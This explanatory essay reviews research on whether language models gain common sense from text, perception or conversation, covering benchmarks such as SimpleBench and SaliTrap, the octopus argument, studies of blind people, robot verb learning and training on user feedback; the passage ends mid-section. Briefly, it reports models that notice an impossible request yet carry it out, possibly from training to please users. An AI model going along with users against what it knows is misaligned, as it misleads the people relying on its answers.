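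The human average on SimpleBench is 83.7%, and models may now have passed it. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a software company's record of the leaderboard on 8 September, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%, but Tabbit marks these figures as unverified. The human average comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. It has a standard error of about 2.5 points, even before allowing for differences between people, so a lead of 3 points is weak evidence that the models do better.

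Strong models still fail some much simpler questions. Jo (2026) recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* that in February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four said walk. The answer can depend heavily on the surrounding instructions. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 said "drive" in all 100 trials when its only instructions were a short template for structuring its reasoning. With the same template inside two longer prompts, it said "drive" in 0 and 6 of 20 trials.

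Even a correct answer is ambiguous evidence of common sense, because a model may say "drive" to the car wash question either because the car has to be there or because it has learnt that driving is the safer answer to questions of this kind. To distinguish these explanations, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a small edit, such as changing "couch" to "lamp". In one version, an unstated constraint makes the cautious option right, and the other version removes the constraint, making that option wrong. Their measure, selectivity, is the share of cautious answers when the constraint applies minus the share when it doesn't. A model that always chooses the cautious option would therefore have a selectivity of zero, even though it would answer the car wash question correctly.

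| | Cautious when the constraint applies | Cautious when it doesn't | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

These results are for the model versions available in July 2026. Of the ten models tested, only DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the human raters. The raters' own score is inflated because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the questions. Models did worst when something had to be physically present, as in the car wash example. On average, they said "drive" only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

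Li and colleagues also looked at the probabilities that seven smaller, openly available models gave to "walk" and "drive" as the distance grew from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Distance should matter for a trip to a coffee shop but not for a trip to a car wash, where the car has to be brought along. Yet the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both, and the models were only more inclined to drive to the car wash at each distance. Six of the seven didn't switch to "drive" until the car wash was between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away. This looks a lot like the shortcut in the oven stories, where a model relies on an association that usually works instead of keeping track of the situation.

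Models may have the relevant facts even when they fail to use them. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called SaliTrap from 1,145 requests that can't be carried out, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. They surrounded the impossible part of each request with figures that make it look like a calculation problem. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. The researchers kept requests that a strong model had already failed, so this result doesn't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. When they asked four of the models about the same facts without the distracting task, each gave a sound answer in over 90% of cases.

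Wu, Xue and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to apply it. However, they repeated the questions only for cases where a model had noticed the problem and gone along with the request anyway. This left out cases where the model never noticed, which made up 60% of all requests for DeepSeek-R1, one of the four models. Their finding that a short warning in the prompt largely fixes the failures is also open to doubt. Every SaliTrap request contains a trap, so a model that simply becomes more suspicious will score higher. When Li and colleagues tried similar warnings on their pairs, only one of twelve combinations of model and prompt improved selectivity, and only slightly.

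If the models have the relevant facts but don't use them, the results are evidence that recorded text is enough to teach knowledge but not judgement. By McCarthy's definition, a program has common sense only if it draws the immediate consequences of what it knows. A model fails to do this if it can explain how car washes work but advises walking to one to get a car washed.

### The octopus argument

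A philosophical objection would apply even to a model with perfect scores. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on text can't learn what any of it means. Their argument rests on a definition and two further premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between an expression and something outside language, namely what a speaker uses it to communicate. They write this relation as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent. To understand *e* is to recover *i*.
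2. A model trained only to predict text sees expressions and never the intents or the things they concern.
3. Expressions alone don't carry enough information to recover the relation.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict the replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. Small talk goes well. When the other speaker describes a coconut catapult she invented, the octopus can get by with "Cool idea, great job!", because similar messages got that reply before. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller say the octopus can't help, because it can't connect "stick" or "bear"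 to actual sticks or bears.

Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current assistants can give sensible advice about bears and sticks, so the story has turned out to be a poor forecast. One reason may be that Bender and Koller assume the octopus would have to memorise what it reads. When people say that a huge amount of text would be enough, they reply that speakers keep having new things to say, so the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. This is true of a system that memorises, but the view that text is enough depends on models that generalise.

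The argument about meaning doesn't depend on the forecast. Bender and Koller consider a model that translates accurately after training only on separate texts in two languages. They grant that this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but suggest it might instead show that translation doesn't require understanding. Test scores can't refute someone who reasons this way about every success.

Bender and Koller make a more important concession about programming languages. They argue that a model trained on Java code can't learn what the programs do, because it never sees one run. Colleagues pointed out that public code includes unit tests, which state what a program should output for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that these tests give a model some weak evidence of what happens when code runs, and that it might learn what Java means from them if its developer has equipped it to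 recognise and interpret them. But a model that has to predict the expected output does better if it works out what the program does, even if no one has told it what a unit test is. Ordinary text can also give some evidence about the world outside it. The forum thread about the sunken sponge, for example, records an action, its result and an explanation.

### Replies to the octopus

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the definition. They say the octopus story assumes that meaning is fixed by reference, the connection between words and objects. In their view, much of a concept's meaning is its conceptual role, or how it relates to other concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives "justice", "prime number" and "quark" as examples of words that people understand without having perceived what they stand for. If meaning lies in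 the relations between a system's internal states, researchers have to examine those states to find out whether a model has any meaning, because knowing that it was trained on text doesn't settle the question.

Explaining meaning by inference suits common sense knowledge fairly well. To conclude that a hot tin will scorch a table, a system needs the right connections between "hot", "metal", "wood" and "scorch", and text may supply them. But *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) objects that even theories that explain meaning by inference need some links to the world, from seeing a cat to saying "cat", and from words to action. A system that knows everything about how "hot" relates to "scorch" still can't tell whether a particular tin is hot without information about that tin.

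Another reply accepts that words must refer to things but holds that a model can get this reference from text. People can talk about the Andromeda galaxy without ever having seen it, because they belong to a community that has long used the name. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen argue that language models may inherit reference from that community's writing. The argument is weaker if a speaker must intend to use a word as others do, because it is unclear whether a model can intend anything.

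Coelho Mollo and Millière answer their own vector grounding problem with a theory from the philosophy of mind. On this theory, an internal state represents something in the world if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so, because a process such as evolution or training selected it to do so. They think training on people's preferences can give a model's states this function. If raters prefer correct baking advice, for example, training favours states that track how baking works. They argue that next-word prediction can do the same, but claim this only for limited domains. Their broader argument therefore relies partly on human judgement, so it supports the conversational view more than the purely textual one.

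*Agentic Large Language Models* reports a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers thought a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick argues that researchers should settle this disagreement by studying what models represent, not by thought experiments alone.

### What the scores can't separate

The leading models of 2026 have trained not only on a fixed body of text but also on images, people's ratings, and trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Their successes therefore don't prove that text is enough. Nor do they refute Bender and Koller's argument, which is explicitly limited to systems trained only to predict text. The Winograd systems of 2019 are a clearer case because they had learnt from text and labelled sentences, but the test they passed was a poor one. Small models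 trained on about as many words as a child hears allow better-controlled comparisons, though they are much less capable.

The extra training makes failures hard to interpret too. When a SaliTrap model detects that a request is impossible but carries it out anyway, the corpus may have taught it too little about the world, or people's ratings may have taught it to go along with what the user asks.

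## The view that words must be tied to perception and action

In the tests with paired questions, language models did worst when something had to be physically present, such as the car at the car wash. People who have driven through a car wash are unlikely to forget that the car has to be there. Supporters of the perceptual view think that words get their meaning from such experience, and that no amount of reading can replace it.

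Their argument applies to learning from conversation as much as to learning from reading. A teacher who answers questions in Chinese doesn't obviously help Harnad's learner with the Chinese dictionary, because her answers are words too. If the learner asks what "scorch" means and she says "burn slightly", the learner has only gained another definition. She could show what the word means by pointing at the black ring a hot tin left on the table, but only if the learner can see it.

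Not every word needs to be tied directly to perception and action. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description. For machines, the question is which words need a direct link to experience and how much a learner can then learn from descriptions.

### From the radio to the social world

In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) make the fullest case in language research for the perceptual view. They start from a line that teachers of the subject often repeat, "You can't learn language from the radio", and treat the internet as a modern radio. They argue that text falls short because writers assume readers perceive the same world and so leave much of it unwritten. They also think that some of the physical knowledge people need to understand language may be impossible to put into words. If they are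 right, even a patient teacher couldn't convey all of that knowledge through conversation.

"Experience Grounds Language" ranks learners by five "world scopes", each including the one before. The first is a small, curated corpus, and the second is everything on the web. The third adds sight and sound, the fourth adds a body that can act, and the fifth adds other people.

To show the difference, they ask whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A learner with a small corpus might know only that the words are nouns for things people can hold. A learner with the whole web could also know that oranges and baseballs both roll. After watching videos, it might see how easily each squashes, but it would probably misjudge the force needed, because people treat baseballs much more roughly than oranges. A learner that had handled all three could explain that an orange and a baseball have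 a similar weight and texture, while an orange and a banana both have peel and are edible.

Current chat assistants can give that last answer without having held an orange. Bisk and colleagues' reading of the 2020 benchmarks has the same problem. They saw diminishing returns on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. Three models of increasing size all scored below 68%, and GPT-3, about ten times larger than the largest of them, gained only eight points. Models have since improved greatly on harder tests, including SimpleBench, though not by training on text alone.

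Bisk and colleagues give stricter tests for the higher scopes. A learner hasn't reached the third scope if it could do its task without perceiving anything. It hasn't reached the fourth if someone could list all its possible actions and their consequences. To reach the fifth, it must have goals it can achieve only by cooperating with a person.

Their argument for the fifth scope is very close to the conversational view. One co-author, Angeliki Lazaridou, had argued for learning through communication in 2016. A toddler who tries out "You're so lame!" learns the words' effect from how people react. "Don't be a fool!" may hurt somebody who once struggled at school and amuse somebody else. Bisk and colleagues say that a learner has to take part in such exchanges to find out their effects, and that such experiments are "simply not possible with a fixed corpus".

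Researchers still disagree about whether a machine can learn common sense from conversation without sharing a world with people. Mikolov and colleagues planned to teach their machine through language and add images only if necessary. Bisk and colleagues think conversation should build on perception and action, and they say a chatbot lacks the social standing that their last scope requires.

One of their examples supports this order better than the other. A user can tell a chatbot in writing, with no camera, that "Don't be a fool!" hurt her. The other example is the word "BULL" on a fence. A walker has to infer, from where the walker and the sign are, that the bull is on the far side of the fence from the writing. A machine could discuss the sign from a description, but it couldn't use the warning in a field without perceiving the field.

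*A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs* (2024) uses a stricter standard for what counts as having a body. According to the paper, most machines already have a physical form, and what matters is that people gain access to objects by acting on them, in surroundings where others also live and act. A chatbot with a camera would still be far from meeting this standard.

### What people blind from birth know

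People blind from birth provide some evidence of how far words can replace a missing sense. The philosopher John Locke believed a blind person might learn to call marigolds yellow but still think yellow was a texture. Experiments have mostly contradicted this. Blind adults know, for example, that orange is more like red than like blue.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested this knowledge in more detail. They gave 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, and asked them to sort the cards by shape, skin texture and colour. They then compared how often each group put the same two animals in one pile. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the groups' agreement was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour.

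Blind and sighted participants agreed least about colour, even though sighted participants described it with the fewest and most consistent words. If blind people mainly remembered what sighted people had told them, they should have done best on colour, because it was the easiest to describe. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers. This doesn't work for colour, because animals as different as polar bears and swans are both white.

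Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, replied that what sighted people say is little help in learning the typical colours of animals. Kim and colleagues measured how consistently sighted people name colours when asked, which can differ from how often they mention them in ordinary talk; few people remark, for example, that a crow is black. This weakens the argument from colour, because the low agreement might mean only that blind people had not heard the descriptions. The high agreement on shape, which is hard to describe, still suggests inference.

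Conversation can also easily supply descriptions that a person has never heard. A blind person who wants to know the colour of a hippo can ask, and one answer is enough. Size is harder to settle this way, because no single answer would correct a whole ranking of animals. Kim and colleagues also had participants rank 13 animals by size and compared each ranking with that of a separate sighted group. Average agreement was 81% for sighted participants and 50% for blind ones. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes one difference, that only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows.

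Other researchers have also found that blind and sighted people differ most on animals. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people shared much of sighted people's knowledge but differed in fine detail, most of all for animals. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that the two groups' judgements of similarity differed more for birds and mammals than for places. It adds that sighted people in industrialised societies rely heavily on appearance when they compare animals, while experts and people who live closer to nature rely more on behaviour and habitat. Some of the gap may therefore come from sighted city dwellers' reliance on appearance rather than from anything blind people lack.

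Members of the same laboratory later added a language model to the comparison. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people blind from birth, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, but having many colours helps only one object in each pair do its job. Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave higher numbers for that object.

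On average, a sighted person's answers had a correlation of 0.72 with those of a sighted reference group, and a blind person's had a correlation of 0.59. GPT-4's answers had an average correlation of 0.5 with those of blind and sighted people alike. When asked for reasons, a blind participant said that bright colours in a fairy-tale book would hold a child's attention. GPT-4's explanation of its answer about manuals referred to the ones it had "seen", although Hauptman and colleagues had chosen it as a model without visual experience.

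All this is good evidence that people can infer things they have never perceived, including things nobody has told them. It is weaker evidence that machines without senses can do the same. People who can't see still touch hot tins, walk around furniture and talk with others in the same room, so they have a lot of experience to reason from.

### What language models recover

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, directly tested what a model without a body misses. They used about 4,442 English words that thousands of people had already rated on several scales. Seven scales, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, are not directly about the senses. Six measure how strongly people experience the thing through a particular sense, such as a flower through smell. Five cover actions with a part of the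 body, such as the hands or the torso. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini, received the same instructions as the people.

People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues used that disagreement as the standard for judging models. They counted the comparisons in which they found no evidence that a model's ratings differed from a person's more than another person's did.

| Kind of rating | Comparisons | Model no less like a person |
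|---|---|---|
| Not directly about the senses | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Actions | 20 | 2 |

All six successes on senses and actions came from GPT-4. GPT-3.5 and PaLM, the two models that Xu and colleagues class as text-only, had none in 22 comparisons.

According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4 was also trained on images, and it improved most over GPT-3.5 on ratings closely connected with vision. The strength of that connection accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement across scales, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. These are only correlations, and training on images may not have caused the improvements, because the newer models also differ from the older ones in other ways and the companies haven't disclosed the details.

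This classification also complicates the experiment on colours, because Hauptman and colleagues describe their version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, while Xu and colleagues say that GPT-4 learned from text and images. The two teams may be describing different versions. If Hauptman and colleagues' version learned from images too, its colour estimates can't show how much information about colour there is in text alone.

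Xu and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the weak results on actions. People may seldom describe bodily movements, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. A teacher could supply better descriptions, which would help if the first explanation is right but wouldn't help much if the second is.

*How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that favours the first explanation. The team trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of 2,358 words, then tested how closely the model's pattern of similarities among other words matched the pattern in people's ratings. The correlation rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Even training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.577. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the match on actions also improved, from 0.105 to 0.345.

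A model with no body can learn a lot about bodily experience from the reports of people who have one. The model was trained on a fixed set of ratings, however, not in conversation with people. When Wu, Conde and colleagues trained it on similar material in a question-and-answer format, its ratings hardly improved, which suggests that much of the gain came from practice at the rating task rather than from learning, say, what a rose smells like to people. Exposure to images evidently doesn't guarantee good answers about vision either. GPT-4o-mini accepts images, but before the extra training, its ratings of how much people experience things by sight had a slightly negative correlation with people's own ratings.

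Researchers who study the general structure of a model's concepts are more optimistic. Qiu (2025) found that language models' representations match people's judgements and closely resemble patterns of brain activity, and concluded that human-like concepts can come from predicting language alone. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports a large and consistent difference between people and 21 models when both list the properties of abstract ideas. People's lists include sensations, feelings and social situations. Yet the same study found features related to these kinds of experience inside Google's Gemma models.

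These results may be compatible. A model could place "flower" correctly among other concepts and still misjudge how much smell matters to people. The practical effect of such an error on common sense is uncertain. A system that underrates the smell of flowers can still give the correct answer that cut flowers should go in water. An error about how heavy a full kettle feels would matter more for a robot that has to lift one.

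### Teaching a robot what "boil" means

Joyce Chai, who also co-wrote *Experience Grounds Language*, had already tried to teach robots verbs by combining demonstrations with talk. In *Interactive Learning of Grounded Verb Semantics towards Human-Robot Communication* (She and Chai, 2017), a robot represents a verb by the change the action makes in the world. When a person asks it to boil the water, the robot replies that it doesn't know how, and the person demonstrates. The robot then compares the state of the kitchen before and after. The difference, such as the water now being hot, becomes a candidate for what "boil" means. Because the robot stores a goal rather than a list of movements, it can plan a different way to reach that goal in a different kitchen.

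A demonstration also changes things unrelated to the verb. In She and Chai's example, the person finishes by putting the pot on a heat pad. The robot can't tell whether the pad is part of boiling, so it asks whether it should always use one. The person says it doesn't have to, and the robot leaves the pad out of the goal. A text might have contained the same information, but the robot couldn't have asked it about this demonstration.

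The robot can also ask which object a word refers to, or whether the microwave door is open. She and Chai used reinforcement learning to teach it when to ask. The robot lost one point for a yes-or-no question if the answer was yes and two if it was no. It lost 6.5 points for an open question, such as "Which is the cup?", and earned 100 for completing the task correctly. They chose 6.5 because people in an earlier study asked yes-or-no questions about 6.5 times as often as open ones. Mikolov and colleagues' Learner had no comparable incentive to limit its demands on its teacher.

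She and Chai report gains of 48% to 145% in new situations over their own earlier method, which learned from demonstrations without asking questions. That range applies only when the robot's sensors were unreliable. The table shows how closely the robot's planned changes matched the correct ones, with 1 meaning an exact match.

| Sensors | Demonstrations only | With questions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
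| Perfect | 0.426 | 0.468 | 10% |
| Fairly reliable | 0.273 | 0.431 | 58% |
| Less reliable | 0.168 | 0.411 | 145% |
| No better than chance | 0.163 | 0.347 | 113% |

The lower figure of 48% comes from a second measure, which compares the robot's sequence of actions with the correct sequence. With perfect sensors, the gain on that measure was only 5%.

Questions therefore helped most when the robot couldn't see properly. A user who tells it that the microwave door is open supplies information it failed to perceive, but doesn't teach it what a verb means. When the robot could already perceive everything, questions still helped, but only a little. This smaller gain is probably the better estimate of what conversation added to its understanding of verbs.

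Choosing questions well also saved the user effort. With fairly reliable sensors, the trained robot asked about 4.7 questions per lesson and 3.7 when carrying out a command. A robot following a hand-written rule asked 7.8 and 6.8, and did slightly worse. But the user in all of these trials was a program built from the same data as the tasks, so it presumably answered correctly however many questions the robot asked. She and Chai planned to test the robot with real people later.

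For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had pairs of people control characters in a shared virtual playroom. One person gave instructions or asked questions, and the other responded by speaking or moving things. DeepMind then trained agents to imitate recordings of these sessions. Like chat logs, the recordings contained no reactions to the agents' own mistakes. In 2022 DeepMind trained its agents further on people's judgements of what the agents had done.

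### Few words or many

The most obvious objection to this work is that it covers so little of the world. She and Chai's data contained 979 commands, with 75 verbs and 215 noun phrases, all for kitchens and living rooms. Bisk and colleagues concede that researchers working with real robots often must restrict them to small grammars or controlled dialogue. One of their examples of controlled dialogue is by their co-author Jesse Thomason, who has worked on robots that learn words by asking people for clarification.

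Besides knowing a word, a robot must be able to notice the property it describes. She and Chai gave their robot a fixed list of properties it could notice, such as whether something is hot or contains water, and said that learning new properties through conversation was future work. If the list had no entry for how brown a crust is, the robot would learn nothing from the woman with the cake, however often she said "darker".

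These experiments also fall short of Bisk and colleagues' own tests. The fourth scope excludes worlds with a closed list of properties and simulated rooms whose possible actions somebody could list. The fifth requires a human partner, and a program that plays the user doesn't count as one. The robots of 2017 therefore provide little evidence about what a machine could learn from people in an unrestricted physical world.

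Supporters of robot learning can now reply that people no longer have to teach a robot every word. Engineers can start with a model trained on huge amounts of text and images, so the robot already has some idea of what boiling is and what a kettle looks like. Its user only has to connect this knowledge to her own kitchen and explain what she wants. The reply is plausible, and chatbots likewise became much easier to correct once they had learned from text.

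It is also consistent with much of the textual view, because a corpus provides the breadth and conversation supplies the local details. But the corpus may be least helpful for actions, which a robot especially needs to understand. Xu and colleagues' models did worst on actions, such as those of the hand and arm. Further training on people's reports might narrow that gap, as it did for GPT-4o-mini, but a robot that lifts a kettle can also measure its weight directly.

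Sharing a kitchen with a robot also changes what a person can teach it by talking. On the telephone, the woman has to describe the colour of her crust, with words such as "nearly chocolate", and the assistant has to assume that they both mean the same brown. If a robot can see the cake, she can wait until the crust looks right and say "like that".

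## How a person's reply becomes a training signal, and what it improves

When someone tells an assistant "no, darker than that", the reply is useful, but ordinary training can't use it in that form. Next-word prediction needs a text to copy, and preference optimisation needs two answers and a choice between them. The reply only shows that the last answer was wrong and roughly how, so a training method still has to work out which of the model's words should become more or less likely.

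Researchers at Facebook began working on this problem in 2016. Their early methods trained a model to predict how people would reply to it. More recent methods use a person's reply to correct the model's previous answer.

### Predicting the teacher's reply

In forward prediction, the learner tries to predict what a teacher will say about an answer. *Dialog-based Language Learning* (Weston, 2016) tested this on very short stories. In one, Mary goes to the hallway, John moves to the bathroom and Mary travels to the kitchen. A student says Mary is in the bedroom, and the teacher replies, "No, the answer is kitchen." Weston wrote ten versions of these lessons. In some, the teacher says only whether the answer is right, while in others it gives the correct answer, a hint such as "they are downstairs", or the relevant fact from the story.

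Learning to predict "no" can teach a machine where Mary is because of the order of the steps. The network first reads the story and the question and assigns a probability to each possible answer. It receives the student's answer only after this step, as a marker on that answer. The marker is only as strong as the probability that the network gave the answer.

Suppose the network gives "kitchen" a probability of 0.90 and "bedroom" 0.02. The marker is then strong if the student says "kitchen" and faint if the student says "bedroom", so the network can learn to predict "yes" after a strong marker and "no" after a faint one. If the network gave every room the same probability of containing Mary, the marker would be equally strong whatever the student said, and the network could only guess the reply. To predict the reply well, it has to give the correct room a high probability. After training,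 Weston removed the layers that predict the reply and used the rest of the network to answer questions.

Forward prediction worked best when the teacher's words contained the correction. In one set of lessons, the student was right only 1% of the time, and the teacher corrected mistakes in words but gave no separate reward. Forward prediction reached 99% accuracy, while a method that copied only rewarded answers reached 29% because there were no rewarded answers to copy. When the teacher said only whether each answer was right, forward prediction reached 30%. On a much larger set of questions about films, it reached 58% with worded corrections, compared with 80% for a model that copied an expert.

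These lessons were easier than talking with people. The teacher was a script that chose from a few fixed phrases, such as six ways of saying "yes" and six of saying "no". The student's wrong answers were also spread evenly. When Weston changed the student so that half its wrong answers were "bathroom", accuracy in one of the yes-or-no lessons fell from 93% to 68%.

Weston generated the student's answers by a fixed rule, so the network trained on a teacher's replies to mistakes it hadn't made. This weakens the claim that recorded conversations are useless because they don't respond to the learner. *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016) then tried forward prediction with a learner that updated itself from replies to its own answers. One kind of reply can dominate such training, so the researchers sorted the replies into groups and trained on each group equally.

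### Asking for a better answer

In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes, Weston and colleagues (2019) used forward prediction in a chatbot that made small talk with paid crowdworkers. They called it a self-feeding chatbot because it collected new training examples from its own conversations. It chose each remark from about 128,000 that people had written.

A separate network estimated how satisfied the person was. If she seemed satisfied, her next remark became an example for the chatbot to imitate. If she seemed dissatisfied, the chatbot apologised and asked, "What should I have said instead?" It later learned to predict her answer.

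Users' reactions were a much better guide to the chatbot's mistakes than its own uncertainty. After training on 1,000 rated exchanges, the satisfaction network caught 84% of the bad turns, and 84% of the turns it flagged were bad. When Hancock and colleagues used the chatbot's uncertainty instead, only 39% of the flagged turns were bad at the best setting. A remark such as "What are you talking about?" is easy to recognise as a complaint. This supports the idea that people's reactions can reveal mistakes that a machine wouldn't otherwise ask about.

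The main test was to pick the real next remark in a conversation from 20 candidates. A chatbot trained on 20,000 examples of people talking to each other got 30.3% right. After training on 60,000 remarks from satisfied users and 60,000 answers to its question, it got 39.7%. A chatbot that had started with all 131,000 human examples improved much less, from 44.7% to 46.3%.

On average, 20,000 answers to the chatbot's question helped about as much as 60,000 remarks from satisfied users. In a sample, only 53% of the answers were things the chatbot could have said word for word. Others were instructions, such as "answer the question about having children!" The chatbot would have sounded ridiculous imitating them, but learning to predict them still taught it what belonged in the conversation. Imitating its own remarks made the chatbot worse, even when users had seemed happy with them. The smaller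 chatbot's score fell to 22.7%.

Hancock and colleagues also tested whether corrections help more when they concern the chatbot's current mistakes. They trained two chatbots on 40,000 answers each. For the first, they collected all the answers from conversations with the original chatbot. For the second, they collected 20,000 that way, retrained the chatbot, and collected the rest from conversations with the improved version. The second scored 0.4 percentage points higher, a statistically significant difference. Newer remarks from satisfied users brought no such benefit. This is direct evidence for the conversational view, though the effect was small and came from a single round of retraining.

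### Rewriting the failed answer

By 2025 there were large public logs of people talking to much more capable systems. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* used WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers had GPT-4o sort the users' messages.

| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Another try at the same request, with feedback | 26.51% |
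| Another try, without feedback | 4.77% |
| Praise or satisfaction | 1.25% |

After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of users' messages were further tries with feedback, but the researchers define this category broadly. In one published example, a user asks what wearing a hood means in an invented world, then asks how that world's social classes interpret the hood. The researchers count the second question as feedback because it shows what the user cares about, but it could simply be the next thing she wanted to know.

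One version of reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI) uses a person's reply to rewrite the model's answer. For example, a user might ask how to tell when a cake is done, get a baking time, and reply that she judges by colour. The model then rewrites its first answer to describe the colour. Training makes the model more likely to produce the rewrite and less likely to produce the original. This is ordinary preference optimisation, except that the user's reply replaces an annotator's choice.

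The model also gets a persona, a summary in up to five points of how this user likes an assistant to respond. The training method is a version of direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It minimises this loss:

L = −E[ log σ( β ( log [π(y⁺ | x, p) / π₀(y⁺ | x, p)] − log [π(y⁻ | x, p) / π₀(y⁻ | x, p)] ) ) ]

Here x is the conversation so far, p is the persona, y⁺ is the rewrite, and y⁻ is the original answer. π is an answer's probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is its probability under a frozen copy from before training. The first logarithm inside the brackets therefore measures how much more likely the rewrite has become since training began, and the second does the same for the original. β controls how strongly the difference between them counts. σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and E averages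 over all users and examples. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* prints the formula without the minus sign, which makes it a quantity to raise instead of lower.

At the start of training, the two copies of the model assign the same probabilities, so both logarithms are 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the rewrite and halves that of the original, with β set to 1, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to about 0.22. Because the persona p appears in every term, training makes the rewrite more likely for users with that persona. One woman's preference for a dark crust should then have less effect on the answers everyone else gets.

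The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta. They didn't want to train it on ChatGPT's text, so they kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new assistant turns to fit around them. The users had been complaining about ChatGPT's answers, so no user had seen those of Llama's replacement answers that training made less likely. As in Weston's stories, the model learned from replies to somebody else.

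The best-known RLHI result, a score of 77.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, comes from another version of RLHI, which doesn't use follow-up replies. This version generates 64 answers to a request, scores them with a reward model that takes the user's persona into account, and trains on the best and the worst. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a judge model to compare a system's answers with a reference model's, adjusting for length. The table compares the two versions with controls that leave out the reply or the persona. In the second test, the judge was also given a summary of what each user liked and compared the answers with ChatGPT's original ones.

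| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Test with real users' requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without the reply | 34.7% | 46.3% |
| Rewrites made with the reply | 35.2% | 52.0% |
| Reward model without persona | 77.0% | 47.9% |
| Reward model with persona | 77.9% | 51.3% |

On AlpacaEval, the model trained on rewrites made with the user's reply scored only half a point higher than the one trained on rewrites made without it. On the test with real users' requests, the difference was 5.7 points, out of a total gain of 19.5. So the replies helped, but mostly with what particular users wanted. Ten people who compared answers preferred the reply-trained model to the untrained one 72.6% of the time. They weren't asked to compare it with the model trained on rewrites made without the reply, so we can't tell how much of their preference was due to the reply and how much to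 the rewriting.

The researchers also filtered the data, discarding any rewrite that a reward model scored lower than the original, along with pairs that looked low in quality for other reasons. Without this filter, the gains shrank to about 3 points on both kinds of test. The training therefore still depended on a model of what people in general approve of, and the user's reply affected the training only where that model agreed with it.

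The researchers also report that average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The users were simulated. The researchers took 10,000 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, in which people had already marked the faulty steps, and generated comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Few real users could find the first wrong step so reliably. The researchers also didn't compare the results with rewrites made without the comment, and such rewrites had accounted for nearly all the gain on AlpacaEval.

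### Scoring the old answer word by word

Rewriting an answer changes many things at once, including some that the user never complained about. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) presents a method that uses the old answer without writing a new one. The method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), calculates how likely the model would have been to choose each word of the old answer if it had already seen the user's reply.

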